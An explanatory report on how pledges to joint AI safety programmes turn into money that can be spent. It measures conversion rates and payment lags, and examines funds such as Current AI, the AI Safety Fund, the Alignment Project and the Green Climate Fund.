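# Paying for joint AI safety programmes when pledges arrive late or incomplete

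## How a pledge becomes money that can be spent

A joint AI safety programme is work on the risks of artificial intelligence that several governments, companies or foundations pay for together. It usually starts with pledges, which are public statements that a party will contribute a stated amount. Most pledges are not binding. After the announcement, the programme still needs a contract, a parliamentary vote or board meeting, one or more payments, a grant decision and months of labour before a piece of work is finished, and the money can be held up at any of these steps. When two people quote different figures for the same programme, both are often right, because one is counting the money pledged and the other the money received.

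Joint AI safety programmes often pay for shared evaluation infrastructure: the staff, secure computing, test sets and access rights that several parties use to test or audit AI models. Governments run part of it through AI security institutes, which some countries call safety institutes. These technical bodies help governments and society "understand the risks posed by advanced AI systems", according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024). The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, which has had three names since 2024, is now CAISSI, a Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models for safety and capabilities, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

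Nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of their AI safety institutes in November 2024. The members run joint tests, share results and write guidance, but their mission statement does not mention a budget. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and that the UK coordinates it. The network completed its first guide for outside evaluators in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

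Those outside evaluators are the other part of the infrastructure. They test models independently of the companies that built them, and many are non-profits. METR, one of the best known, is a non-profit that studies what the most advanced models can do and what risks they pose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, and that it was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

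One reason to pay for this work jointly is that skilled people are scarce. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* explains, on METR's behalf, that METR has to compete with AI companies for the staff it needs. Governments that each build a complete team also compete for the same people. A fact sheet that the U.S. Department of Commerce issued at the network's launch lists less duplication among the network's aims. It also reports that the members' first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, showed that small differences in method can affect the results. Countries that want comparable results therefore have a reason to run tests together as well as share the cost.

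Independence is another, more disputed reason to have several payers. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for funding mechanisms that leave evaluators confident of their income even after unflattering findings. A single payer can hardly give that assurance. METR lists foundations, pooled philanthropic funds and the UK institute among its donors, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model time from them.

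Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that this amounts to independence. He points to the same people appearing on the boards of the Forum's twelve member organisations, and to money from effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in AI risk. His examples concern careers and funders, and none shows that anyone altered a finding. The overlap also creates a budget risk that he does not discuss. Donors from one circle may well cut back at the same time, so ten of them can offer less security than ten unconnected donors.

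### From announcement to finished work

The World Bank acts as trustee for many funds with several donors, which means it holds their money. Its glossary, *Financial Intermediary Funds (FIFs)*, has a term for nearly every step from pledge to spending. One of these funds, the Pandemic Fund, was set up in 2022 to help low- and middle-income countries prepare for outbreaks. Its accounts give an idea of how much money can sit at each stage.

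A minister, chief executive or foundation head decides to announce a pledge, which the World Bank defines as an "expression of interest" in contributing. The donor does not owe anything yet, so a new government or management can drop the pledge without breaching a contract. By June 30, 2025, pledges and signed contributions to the Pandemic Fund totalled $2,672 million, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025).

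Officials and lawyers on both sides then turn the pledge into a contribution agreement, a signed document that fixes the amount, the payment dates and the conditions. Pledges stall at this stage when the two sides cannot agree on terms or when the donor's priorities change before anyone signs. At the Pandemic Fund, the United States had pledged $1,117 million and signed for $700 million, which accounted for all $417 million of the fund's unsigned pledges.

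An agreement can also set a closing date for spending. According to *Annex 6 FAQs for Non Sovereign Partners* (2024), the World Bank signs a separate agreement for each contribution from a non-government donor. Each agreement names an end-disbursement date, after which nobody can charge expenditure to the fund. If the first payment arrives six months late and the closing date doesn't change, the programme has six months less to spend the same sum.

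A donor may still need approval to pay after signing a pledge, because governments need their parliaments to vote the money and foundation staff often need their board's consent. The World Bank uses the term "qualified contribution" when a donor signs subject to final approval by its own authorities. Approval can come before or after the signature, and in the United States it requires both an authorisation, which permits spending on a purpose, and an appropriation, which supplies the money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to authorise funding for the American centre. In late November, House Republicans were still hoping to pass an AI bill with $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026)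 in the Russian business daily Vedomosti.

Even if that bill becomes law, the centre will depend on the separate appropriations process, in which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* is only a recommendation. In Britain, too, the government can announce money before Parliament votes on it. According to a memorandum on the UK Parliament website, the government announced an extra £40.5 million for an AI programme called AI Exemplars in spring 2025. The science department then sought the money through the Supplementary Estimate for 2025–26, a revision of the year's budget.

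Large contributions tend to come in instalments. The trustee requests each one, and the donor's treasury or finance department either pays or holds the payment back because a report is missing, a condition is unmet or it is short of cash. The World Bank includes instalments that are not yet due in "unpaid" contributions and uses "past due" only for those that have missed their date, a distinction easily lost in press coverage. The Pandemic Fund had received $1,732 million and was waiting for another $523 million under signed agreements, the largest part of which was the European Commission's remaining €200 million.

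Once the money is in the account, a governing board chooses the grantees. Weak proposals, disagreement among board members or late payments by other donors can then hold up the money. The Pandemic Fund's board had approved $925 million. The fund calculates how much is available for new awards by taking the money it already holds and subtracting awards it has yet to pay out, so a signed but unpaid pledge adds nothing to the next round of grants.

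Disbursement is the programme's payment to grantees, staff or suppliers. The programme's managers usually release the money once the grantee has signed its own contract, and sometimes only after the grantee reaches a milestone. The Pandemic Fund had transferred $286 million, about a tenth of the headline figure, to agencies that still had to spend it.

Finished work is the last stage, and it needs more than money. The UN MPTF Office, which administers joint funds for United Nations agencies, distinguishes operational closure (the activities are complete) from financial closure (the recipients have settled every bill and returned any unspent money) in its *UN pooled funding key concepts and terms*. A funded body can also work without delivering what its funders expected. The American centre has an allocation of $10 million a year, yet in 2026 it stopped publishing its research and had no permanent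 head, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

The word "commitment" has several meanings along this chain. For the UN office, it is what a donor has signed. The OECD, the club of mostly rich countries that keeps the standard aid statistics, has a stricter definition, which requires a firm written obligation backed by an appropriation or by available funds. At the World Bank, a commitment is the fund's own liability to its grant recipients, which comes several steps later. In a press release, it may mean no more than a pledge. To interpret "committed" in a progress report, a reader needs to know whose commitment it was.

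### Three measures and a worked example

Three measures cover most of what a funder or manager needs to know. Two of them describe the donors. The conversion rate is the amount received by a given date divided by the pledged amount due by that date, and the payment lag is the time between a contribution's due date and its arrival. The third measure, the disbursement rate, describes the programme and is the amount disbursed by a given date divided by the amount received by that date.

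Suppose a government pledges $10 million in two equal instalments, due on January 1, 2027 and January 1, 2028. The first arrives six months late.

| Date of the count | Due so far | Received so far | Conversion rate | Share of the headline sum received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2027 | $5m | $0 | 0% | 0% |
| August 1, 2027 | $5m | $5m | 100% | 50% |
| February 1, 2028, if the second instalment has not come | $10m | $5m | 50% | 50% |

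By August 2027 the donor has paid everything it owed up to then, with a lag of six months. A journalist who wrote "10 pledged, 5 received" that month would give readers the impression that the donor had defaulted on half. Six months later, the same phrase would describe a real shortfall. Readers can distinguish the two cases by the conversion rate, but not by the last column.

The 100% is only partly reassuring, because the delay itself can leave the programme short of money. If payroll is $250,000 a month, the programme had to find $1.5 million elsewhere to cover January to July, or delay hiring staff. If it has paid out $2 million by August, its disbursement rate is 40%, which is normal a month after the first money arrives but would be worrying after two years.

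Real pledges are messier, and a few conventions help:

- A pledge with no payment dates has no amount due, so it has no conversion rate. One can report the share received, or assume a schedule and state the assumption.
- For several instalments, the average lag should weight each by its size. An overdue instalment counts with the lag it has built up so far.
- The rate belongs in the currency of the pledge. Germany paid the Pandemic Fund all of its €169 million, which came to $176 million on arrival; at the exchange rate of June 2025 the same euros would have made about $198 million. Measured in dollars, a donor who paid in full could seem to have fallen short.

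The Pandemic Fund had received 65% of its headline total. Its accounts do not split the unpaid money into overdue and not yet due, so the share of money due that donors had actually paid is uncertain. This conversion rate could be anywhere from 65%, if all the unpaid money was already due, to 100%, if none was. The fund had disbursed about 16% of what donors had paid in.

The UN MPTF Office publishes a "delivery rate", which measures spending after a fund has transferred money to the recipient agencies. It is the amount the agencies report having spent divided by the amount transferred to them, net of refunds. The agencies don't submit their final figures for a year until the following spring, so the rate for the current year can be much too low.

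### Sums that do not belong in one total

A pledge can often be totalled in more than one way. At the launch of the network of institutes, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced "more than $11 million" for research on the risks of AI-generated content. The listed items include $3.8 million from the United States for one fiscal year, $1.42 million a year from Australia's science agency, $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea, and $4.25 million from three private funders. These items add up to $11.27 million with one year of the Korean money and $16.67 million with all four. Both totals are correct, but a programme that budgets the larger sum for its first year will run out of money, and a critic who compares first-year receipts with that sum will wrongly conclude that funders defaulted. Records of multi-year pledges therefore need to show the amount for each year separately.

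New money needs to be distinguished from money already in a budget. The Australian agency "is investing" its annual sum, which could describe a programme that is already years old. Part of the American $3.8 million was for building capacity and deploying AI in countries that receive US aid, with research on AI-generated content as one component. In July 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported a larger pledge, made while the White House's own science adviser expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. The expected fall is a good reason to ask whether the $5 billion came out of other research, though it does not prove that it did. Comparing the funder's budget for the same purpose before and after the announcement is a practical way to check.

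Cash and in-kind contributions (computing power, model access, staff or equipment) also end up in the same total. Free model time saves METR money, but METR cannot use it to pay salaries. An in-kind contribution counts as received when it is ready to use, which may be well after the donor has signed the pledge. A ledger should list in-kind contributions separately from cash and record who set their dollar value.

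Finally, some pledges are firm, while others depend on conditions or further approval. The World Bank calls a contribution conditional when payment depends on conditions written into the agreement, such as a matching sum or a progress report. A qualified contribution depends on approval from the donor's own legislature or other authority, which the programme can do little to influence. Funders in the 2024 announcement were "designating", "investing" or "committing" money, and one had "pledged" it. None of those verbs shows whether a parliament or board had approved the sum, so a manager who wants to hire staff with the money has to ask for the appropriation or the board minutes.

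## Measuring the gap in joint AI safety programmes

A pledge ledger is a table in which a programme or an outside evaluator records each promised payment and what became of it. It has eight columns: the giver, the amount pledged, the form (cash, computing power, staff time), the due date, whether the two sides have signed a contribution agreement, the amount received, the amount disbursed, and the source. Once the due dates and receipts are recorded, the conversion rate and the payment lag are easy to calculate. This is rarely possible for joint AI safety programmes, because funders publish their pledges and, later, the grants they award, but very little about the payments in between.

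The ledger should have a separate row for each instalment. It should also date each source, because programmes rewrite their websites, and use the same name for each giver throughout. One AI research fund listed Eric Schmidt among its donors at launch and later listed Schmidt Sciences, his philanthropic organisation, so a ledger with a row for each would probably count one gift twice.

Empty cells need the most care, because anyone who treats a blank as a zero will accuse donors of default when they have only published nothing. In the tables below, "not stated" means that the funder's announcement omits the item. "Not traced" means that a figure may well exist, for example in a tax filing or annual accounts, but has not been found. A zero belongs only where somebody has confirmed that nothing arrived.

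### A total with no common account

This section starts with the money announced for research on AI-generated content in November 2024, at the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, because the U.S. Department of Commerce broke it down into six lines. Every row here comes from the department's fact sheet.

| Giver | Amount | Form | Due | Agreement signed | Received | Disbursed |
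|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, through USAID | $3.8m | Work in USAID partner countries, partly on AI-generated content | Fiscal year 2025 | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced |
| Australia, through CSIRO | A$2.2m ($1.42m) a year | The agency's own research | Yearly, no end date stated | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not traced |
| South Korea | $1.8m a year for four years | Research through its own AI safety institute | Yearly, first year not stated | Not applicable | Not traced | Not traced |
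| Knight Foundation | $3m | Support for scholarship | Not stated | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced |
| AI Safety Fund | $1m | Research funding | Not stated | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | Not stated | 2025 | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced |

None of these lines is a payment to the Network. Each funder kept its own money and chose its own projects, so there is no common account to check. Australia and South Korea were paying for work at their own national bodies. That money may be quite dependable, since it doesn't have to cross a border or undergo legal review by a second organisation, but an outsider has to look for it in two national budgets.

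The denominator of a conversion rate for these six lines should be the amount due by a given date, rather than either headline total ($11.27 million or $16.67 million). If the Australian and Korean payments began in 2025 and all the one-off sums fall due by the end of 2026, the funders would owe $14.49 million by then: $8.05 million in one-off sums, $2.84 million from Australia and $3.6 million from South Korea. This schedule is an assumption, but it is a better basis for judging the funders than either total.

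The largest single-year funding line, USAID's $3.8 million, is also the most likely to have failed. The American aid agency was to spend the money in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025, but the US government dismantled the agency during that year. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a second copy of the fact sheet, was last updated on February 4, 2025, and still includes the line. It is unclear whether USAID made any awards before it closed, whether another department took them over, or whether the money went unspent. The fact sheet names no recipient, so any award would be hard to find in federal records.

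If the whole sum was lost, the one-year total drops by a third, to $7.47 million. But the row should stay in the ledger as "not traced" until someone finds an award or a cancellation. Deleting it would make the remaining funders look better than they should, and no one has shown enough to record it as a default.

The $1 million from the AI Safety Fund has a different problem, because that fund is itself a pool of pledges that AI companies and philanthropists announced in 2023. Adding the Network's total to the fund's total therefore counts the $1 million twice. The fund asked for proposals on synthetic (AI-generated) content in late 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, but none of the eleven project titles in that announcement mentions the subject. Titles are weak evidence, since a project on AI agents could include some work on fake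 images or text, but nothing in the list indicates where the $1 million went.

### A headline without amounts for each giver

Current AI is a non-profit that funds open AI tools and data in the public interest, and auditing AI systems is among its aims. Safety is only part of its work, but its $400 million is far more than any of the AI safety funds discussed here has raised. The MacArthur Foundation's launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), attributes the sum to the French government, a philanthropic body called AI Collaborative, and other governments, foundations and companies, but gives no amount for any of them. France gave €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. The other $300 million or so has no public breakdown.

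Even the number of governments is uncertain. The text of the launch release mentions eight, while the list at the end has nine. The French foreign ministry counted ten, including India, which is not on the list. Euronews (2025) counted eleven and included Slovakia, where the release has Slovenia. The confusion matters less than it might seem because, according to the ministry, the ten governments signed a charter promising to support the partnership, which a government can do without paying anything. A ledger should list these countries only if they have named a sum.

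How fast Current AI should spend depends on whether its money is an endowment or is meant to be spent within a few years. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, wrote that the donors were endowing a foundation. An endowed foundation invests its capital and spends a small share each year; at 5%, $400 million would fund $20 million of work a year. The launch release calls the money an "investment", and if the donors expected Current AI to spend it over five years, it would spend $80 million a year. The public documents don't settle which the donors intended.

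In June 2026, sixteen months after the launch, Current AI made its first grants, totalling $3.2 million, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The figure comes from an article in The Next Web that draws partly on an interview the chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, gave to TechCrunch. A ledger should label it as a press figure because it does not come from audited accounts. The grants amount to 0.8% of the headline sum, which would be low even by the endowment standard.

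Current AI has certainly spent more than that in total. It worked with the Indian government's language unit on a pocket device that runs AI offline in 22 languages. *Open Source AI Gap Map* (Willison, 2026) describes another product, an index of open-source AI with detailed entries on 421 tools, models and datasets. Ten organisations each supplied a component in kind, such as a model or computing power, for a chatbot that Current AI launched in Geneva in July 2026. The cost of all this work, especially salaries, has not been traced. The 0.8% is therefore a minimum, and actual spending could be some way above it.

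Part of the $400 million may also not be intended for Current AI's account. MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* says that the foundation's own grantmaking "contributes to" its commitment to Current AI. This most naturally means that MacArthur counts some grants it makes directly. Such grants can serve the partnership's aims, but Current AI cannot also spend that money, so the full $400 million may never appear in its accounts.

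The fundraising target should be left out of the ledger, because no donor owes the $2.1 billion that has not been pledged. MacArthur's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* gives the target as $2.5 billion over five years. Readers can check whether the pledged total is growing, and there is little sign that it is. The total was $400 million at the launch in February 2025 and "over $400 million" both in Current AI's own posts that July and in The Next Web's article a year later.

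When The Next Web asked whether $3.2 million was enough to make a difference, Bdeir answered, "Scale is not always the measure". That is a fair defence of four small grants to communities that large companies neglect, but a funder still can't tell from it where the rest of the money is.

### Two funds with grants to show

The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project both pay for research on the safety of advanced AI. They are smaller than Current AI, but their public records include lists of funded projects, the area where Current AI's record has the least detail.

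The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Its four founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four philanthropic donors contributed more than $10 million in total; this report does not trace how much each gave. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, was to run the fund, and its announcement, *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), promised a call for proposals "within the next few months". The first grants instead went to researchers whom the fund had approached itself. It was awarding them in April 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, and planned to publish the recipients' names in July. The next update on its grants dates from November 2024, and the open calls for proposals came out late that year, about a year after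 the launch.

In June 2025, before the fund had announced any winners from those calls, Meridian announced that it was closing. The Forum took over management of the fund. In December 2025 it named eleven grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, who "have received more than $5 million". According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems. This report has not traced how much remains or how large the first round was. If the fund had exactly $10 million and the second round came to exactly $5 million, the first round and the remainder would total $5 million.

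There is no sign that the fund lost money when Meridian closed, though the closure may have caused delays. It also removed a layer of separation between the grantees and the companies whose models they study. Meridian awarded the grants as an independent administrator, whereas the present manager is an association founded by such companies. In a joint programme, who holds the money is as important as who gives it. It is also worth recording in the ledger what happens to the balance if the organisation holding it closes.

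The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. The institute launched it on July 30, 2025 with over £15 million and nine partners, including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and two Canadian bodies. By February 2026, six more partners had joined, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and the total had risen by £12 million to £27 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's £5.6 million is the only individual contribution with a public figure, and there is none for the British government's share.

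Officials changed how they described the £27 million over the year. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that the money "will now be made available" and that the two companies had pledged new funding. By August, the project's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, described over £27 million as awarded to over 60 projects. The awards average around £450,000, within a range from £50,000 to £1 million, and are paid on a separate schedule.

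UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* states that the institute pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, and can make one payment in advance in exceptional cases. The same rule applies to its Challenge Fund, a smaller scheme described in UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Suppose that all 60 projects started on March 1, 2026, would run for two years and cost the same every month. Together they would use £1.125 million a month. By the end of September they would have worked for seven months and been reimbursed for six, receiving £6.75 million, or 25% of the awards. A critic could present that 25% as a failure even though every payment would have arrived on time.

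The £27 million is also not held in a single fund, and each funder in the coalition can score applications by its own criteria and issue its own grant terms. Amii (2026) reported that two of the Canadian projects received their funding from a research programme at the Canadian institute CIFAR. The support can also include cloud computing credits, but it is not stated whether the £27 million includes them. The partners share a call for proposals and a selection process, while much of the money may stay with whoever pledged it. This spares them from setting up a common trust fund, but it also means that nobody has to publish a total for the money received, and nobody appears to have done so.

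In February 2026 both the institute and the government expected the project's second round to open that summer, and UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* repeated that forecast in March. By August the website read: "We are unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute still expected to run other academic grant programmes, and it gave no reason for the change. The first round had used the entire £27 million, so a shortage of new pledges is one obvious possibility, but the workload of managing 60 new grants could explain the change equally well. The programme itself had raised the expectation of a summer call, and as far as anyone can tell, no donor broke a promise. A research group that had put off other applications to wait for the call would still be short of money, so a good ledger records the programme's own promises as well as the donors'.

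### Figures that people mistake for receipts

The Global Biodiversity Framework Fund, which finances nature conservation in developing countries, shows that better reporting helps but that readers can still misinterpret the figures. The fund opened in August 2023. By October 2026 it had $446 million in commitments from 14 national governments and two regional ones, allAfrica reported, and it had "programmed" $362.1 million, meaning it had assigned that money to particular projects, 82 in all. The programmed amount is 81% of commitments. This percentage measures how quickly the fund finds uses for its commitments, and should not be read as a conversion rate or a disbursement rate.

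The difference can be large. At the Pandemic Fund, only 31% of the money the board had approved had reached the agencies that carry out the projects. If the biodiversity fund had paid out the same proportion of its programmed money, about $112 million would have left its account, or a quarter of the commitments. This is only an illustration, since the funds differ in rules and age, and the actual payments are not traced. The numerator also needs a cut-off date. At a conference in Yerevan that October, donors promised the biodiversity fund another $60 million, and Germany planned to add €50 million by the end of the year. None of that money can have paid for projects the fund had already approved.

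OpenAI is the older cautionary example. In 2015 its backers announced $1 billion for what was then a non-profit research laboratory. TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman’s AI vision* (2023) reported, from tax filings, that the original non-profit had financial assets in the tens of millions of dollars. These two figures don't show how much of the pledge arrived, because assets are what is left after spending. A laboratory that had received $500 million and spent $450 million would also have $50 million in the bank. Filling in the "received" cell requires adding up the contributions on each year's tax return. This report does not do that, so the gap between OpenAI's pledge and its receipts remains unknown in the ledger.

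The table below puts the programmes side by side, with awarded and programmed money in a column of its own.

| Programme | Pledged | Amounts known by giver | Due dates | Agreements signed | Received | Awarded or programmed | Disbursed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network, 2024 | $11.27m (one year of Korean money) | All six | Partly stated | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | U.S. Department of Commerce |
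| Current AI | Over $400m | France, €100m | Not stated | Not traced | Not traced | $3.2m | Not traced | The Next Web |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m | Not traced | Not stated | Not traced | Not traced | Second round over $5m; first not traced | Over $5m in the second round | Frontier Model Forum |
| Alignment Project | £27m | OpenAI, £5.6m | Not stated | Not traced | Not traced | Over £27m | Not traced | UK AI Security Institute, UK government |
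| OpenAI, 2015 | $1bn | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | Not applicable | Not traced | TechCrunch, for later assets only |
| Global Biodiversity Framework Fund | $446m | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | Not traced | $362.1m | Not traced | allAfrica |

The "received" column is empty, so no conversion rate can be calculated for any of the six. The biodiversity fund's missing figures very probably exist, because large multi-donor funds tend to publish trustee reports like the Pandemic Fund's. There is less reason to think such figures exist for the AI programmes, and their announcements also give hardly any due dates.

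The AI Safety Fund comes closest to a usable record, because the Forum wrote that the Fund's grantees "have received" the money. If so, the donors must have paid in at least $5 million plus the cost of the first round. A programme that hasn't borrowed must have received at least as much as it has paid out, so its published grants set a minimum for its income when it doesn't publish that figure.

### How long the first grant took

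Dates are easier to find than payments, so the next table shows the months from each fund's public launch to its first grants. For comparison, it includes a fund with a single donor, the People-First AI Fund, which supports community organisations in the United States. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes it.

| Fund | Launch | First grants | Months | Size of the first grants |
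|---|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund (one giver) | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 | $40.5m of $50m |
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | April 2024 | 6 | Not traced |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | February 2026 | 7 | £27m of £27m |
| Current AI | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 | $3.2m of over $400m |

The AI Safety Fund's gap of six months would be thirteen if measured to the November 2024 update. The fund chose the researchers for its first grants itself, which is faster than holding an open competition.

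Whether an organisation with grant staff already existed is a likelier explanation for most of the difference in delay than the number of givers. The OpenAI Foundation's quick start is consistent with more givers causing more delay, but the Alignment Project ran a two-stage international competition in seven months with nine partners besides the AI Security Institute at launch, more than the AI Safety Fund's eight donors. The institute had run a grant scheme before, with 20 projects under way, and had opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025. The AI Safety Fund hired an administrator. Current AI had to set up its own organisation first. Current AI (2025) announced an interim committee three months after the Paris launch and was recruiting its first chief executive two months after that.

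Four funds are too few to prove that using an existing grantmaker saves time, and the funds differ in other ways. For example, the OpenAI Foundation gave unrestricted grants to 208 community groups, which takes less technical judgement than choosing between proposals in learning theory. Still, the comparison suggests that a joint programme could save most of a year by placing its money with a body that already makes grants, provided that body is not about to close.

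### When slow spending is prudent

People who run slow funds can reasonably argue that donors do not want a programme to spend quickly on poor projects, and that good selection takes time. The Alignment Project's timetable allowed one week between the application deadline in September 2025 and the results of the first stage. More than 800 applications arrived, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets, sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and chose 60. It had planned to issue funding agreements from November 5 and announced the grants about three months later, in February. It may have signed some agreements well before the announcement. Even if it signed none, three months is a modest delay for giving 800 applications more than a week's attention.

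Payment in arrears also slows disbursement for a good reason. It protects public money from teams that take a grant and produce nothing, although it leaves small organisations to cover several weeks of salaries themselves. Endowments, too, are meant to spend slowly. A low disbursement rate is therefore not evidence of default, and the objection is right to that extent.

It does not excuse every delay, however. The AI Safety Fund asked for proposals in late 2024, received over 100, and announced the results in December 2025. The Alignment Project dealt with about eight times as many in five months. The number of applications therefore can't explain the difference, but a smaller staff or the change of administrator halfway through might. The fund may also have paid its grantees long before it named them. The Forum has not published the dates of the individual payments, which would settle this.

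Delays in funding can make AI safety research out of date. The AI Safety Fund's first round supported only research on models that companies had already released. A researcher who designed a test in late 2024 around the models then available could well find a year later that the companies had moved to new ones, and would have to redo some of the work. Programme managers who defend a delay as prudent should be able to explain why the extra months improved the choice of projects enough to outweigh that loss.

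For a funder or a board member, the quickest check is the cash balance. If a programme has received its money and is spending it on a timetable published beforehand, its managers are being careful. If the money has arrived but there is no timetable, the donors have kept their word and the managers need to explain the gap. If the money hasn't arrived, the donors need to explain it, and the quality of the selection process is irrelevant. Outsiders can already compare the Alignment Project's timetable with its results. At Current AI, there is no public record of where $396.8 million of the original $400 million is. It could be in a bank account or still in the donors' own budgets, or some of it may have gone on staff, products and grants that the donors made directly. A line in an annual report giving the cash received to date would distinguish between these possibilities.

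## Why contributions arrive late or short

A contributor may pay late because it cannot pay yet or because it has decided that waiting is to its advantage. The programme's manager cannot tell which from the missing payment alone. A reminder and a corrected invoice can release money held up by a ministry's procedures, but they will not persuade a donor that is waiting for others to pay first. Procedures differ between governments, companies and foundations, so finding the cause of a delay starts with identifying the type of contributor.

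### Governments

Most legislatures vote money one year at a time, so a minister who announces a five-year pledge usually has authority over at most one year of it. Fiscal years also start at different times, in October in the United States and April in Britain, while a programme may run its payroll by calendar year. Congress often opens the year with a stopgap law that holds agencies near the previous year's spending and generally bars new activities. A first contribution to a joint programme is a new activity, so it could be delayed for months, whereas a renewal might go through on time.

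An agency can close before it pays, as USAID may have done with its $3.8 million. If the contribution agreement names the government, and not only the agency, as the contributor, the programme can still ask the government to pay.

Exchange rates change the value of a payment even when the donor keeps its pledge. Because the euro rose, a late German payment to the Pandemic Fund would have brought in more dollars. If the euro had fallen, a programme that pays its staff in dollars would have had to cut posts although its donor had paid in full.

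A change of government can do far more damage, as the United States' pledge to the Green Climate Fund shows. The fund, part of the UN climate system, helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. President Obama pledged $3 billion in 2014.

| Date | President | Event | Paid so far | Pledged and unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Obama | Pledge of $3bn | $0 | $3bn |
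| March 2016 | Obama | Payment of $500m | $0.5bn | $2.5bn |
| January 2017 | Obama | Payment of $500m | $1bn | $2bn |
| 2017 to 2021 | Trump | No payment | $1bn | $2bn |
| April 2023 | Biden | Payment of $1bn | $2bn | $1bn |
| December 2023 | Biden | New pledge of $3bn | $2bn | $4bn |
| January 2025 | Trump | Cancellation of all unpaid pledges | $2bn | $0 |
| January 2026 | Trump | Withdrawal from the fund | $2bn | $0 |

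Even the two presidents who wanted to pay delivered only a third of what they had pledged. One of the main reasons, according to a news article republished by Changemakr, was that Congress has to approve contributions to the fund, and Republicans controlled all or part of it both times. The money that did arrive took an average of about five years from the 2014 announcement, and the last billion dollars took more than eight.

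Secretary of State Marco Rubio cancelled the remaining $4 billion in US pledges to the Green Climate Fund in a letter to the UN Secretary-General (Mathiesen, 2025, *Trump rescinds $4B in US pledges for UN climate fund*). The letter was dated January 27, 2025, a week after Trump's inauguration (Velyka, *Trump withdraws $4 billion that the US promised to contribute*). No country had cancelled a pledge to the fund before. A year later, the fund announced that the US Treasury had told it that the US was withdrawing and intended to give up its board seat, both with immediate effect (Green Climate Fund, 2026).

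The last column ends at zero because $4 billion of US pledges was cancelled, not because the United States paid in full. A ledger therefore has to keep the cancelled amount, like the USAID line. If that amount is counted, the United States paid 67% of its first pledge and none of its second.

The sequence also shows two obstacles. Under Obama and Biden, the executive was willing to pay but the legislature was not, which a manager could have learned by checking whether the money had been appropriated. Under Trump, the executive itself refused, and paperwork would not have changed that. The second payment of $500 million came in the last days of Obama's presidency, which suggests that a willing government can sometimes pay early if it expects its successor not to pay. A manager should therefore know the date of each donor's next election and ask for instalments before it.

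Governments can cut back at about the same time, just as donors from one charitable circle can. In May 2026 the United Kingdom told the Green Climate Fund that it was halving its 2023 pledge of £1.6 billion, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026). Carbon Brief's *UK no longer top UN Green Climate Fund donor* explains that the UK had become the top donor after the American cancellation. The cut put it behind Germany, France and Japan. It is hard to tell whether the American exit made the British cut easier, because the UK was reducing its aid budget anyway, which is enough to explain the cut. NRDC also reports that a sister fund, the Global Environment Facility, raised $3.9 billion from a smaller group of donors in April 2026, its lowest total in 20 years.

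### Companies and foundations

A company's pledge often depends on a budget that management can revise during the year, and on directors who may never have voted on the pledge. Until the company signs an agreement, its finance department has no reason to rank the pledge with wages and suppliers' bills. After a merger or reorganisation, the executive who made the promise may have left, and the unit that took over the work may have no budget line for it. Voluntary spending is also easy to cut when revenue falls. A boom can put pledges of computing power at risk too, because the promised capacity is worth more when customers are queuing for it.

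None of the AI programmes in the previous section publishes when its company donors paid, so it is unknown how often each of these things happens. A manager therefore has to ask each company who approved the pledge, which budget it comes from and who can withdraw it.

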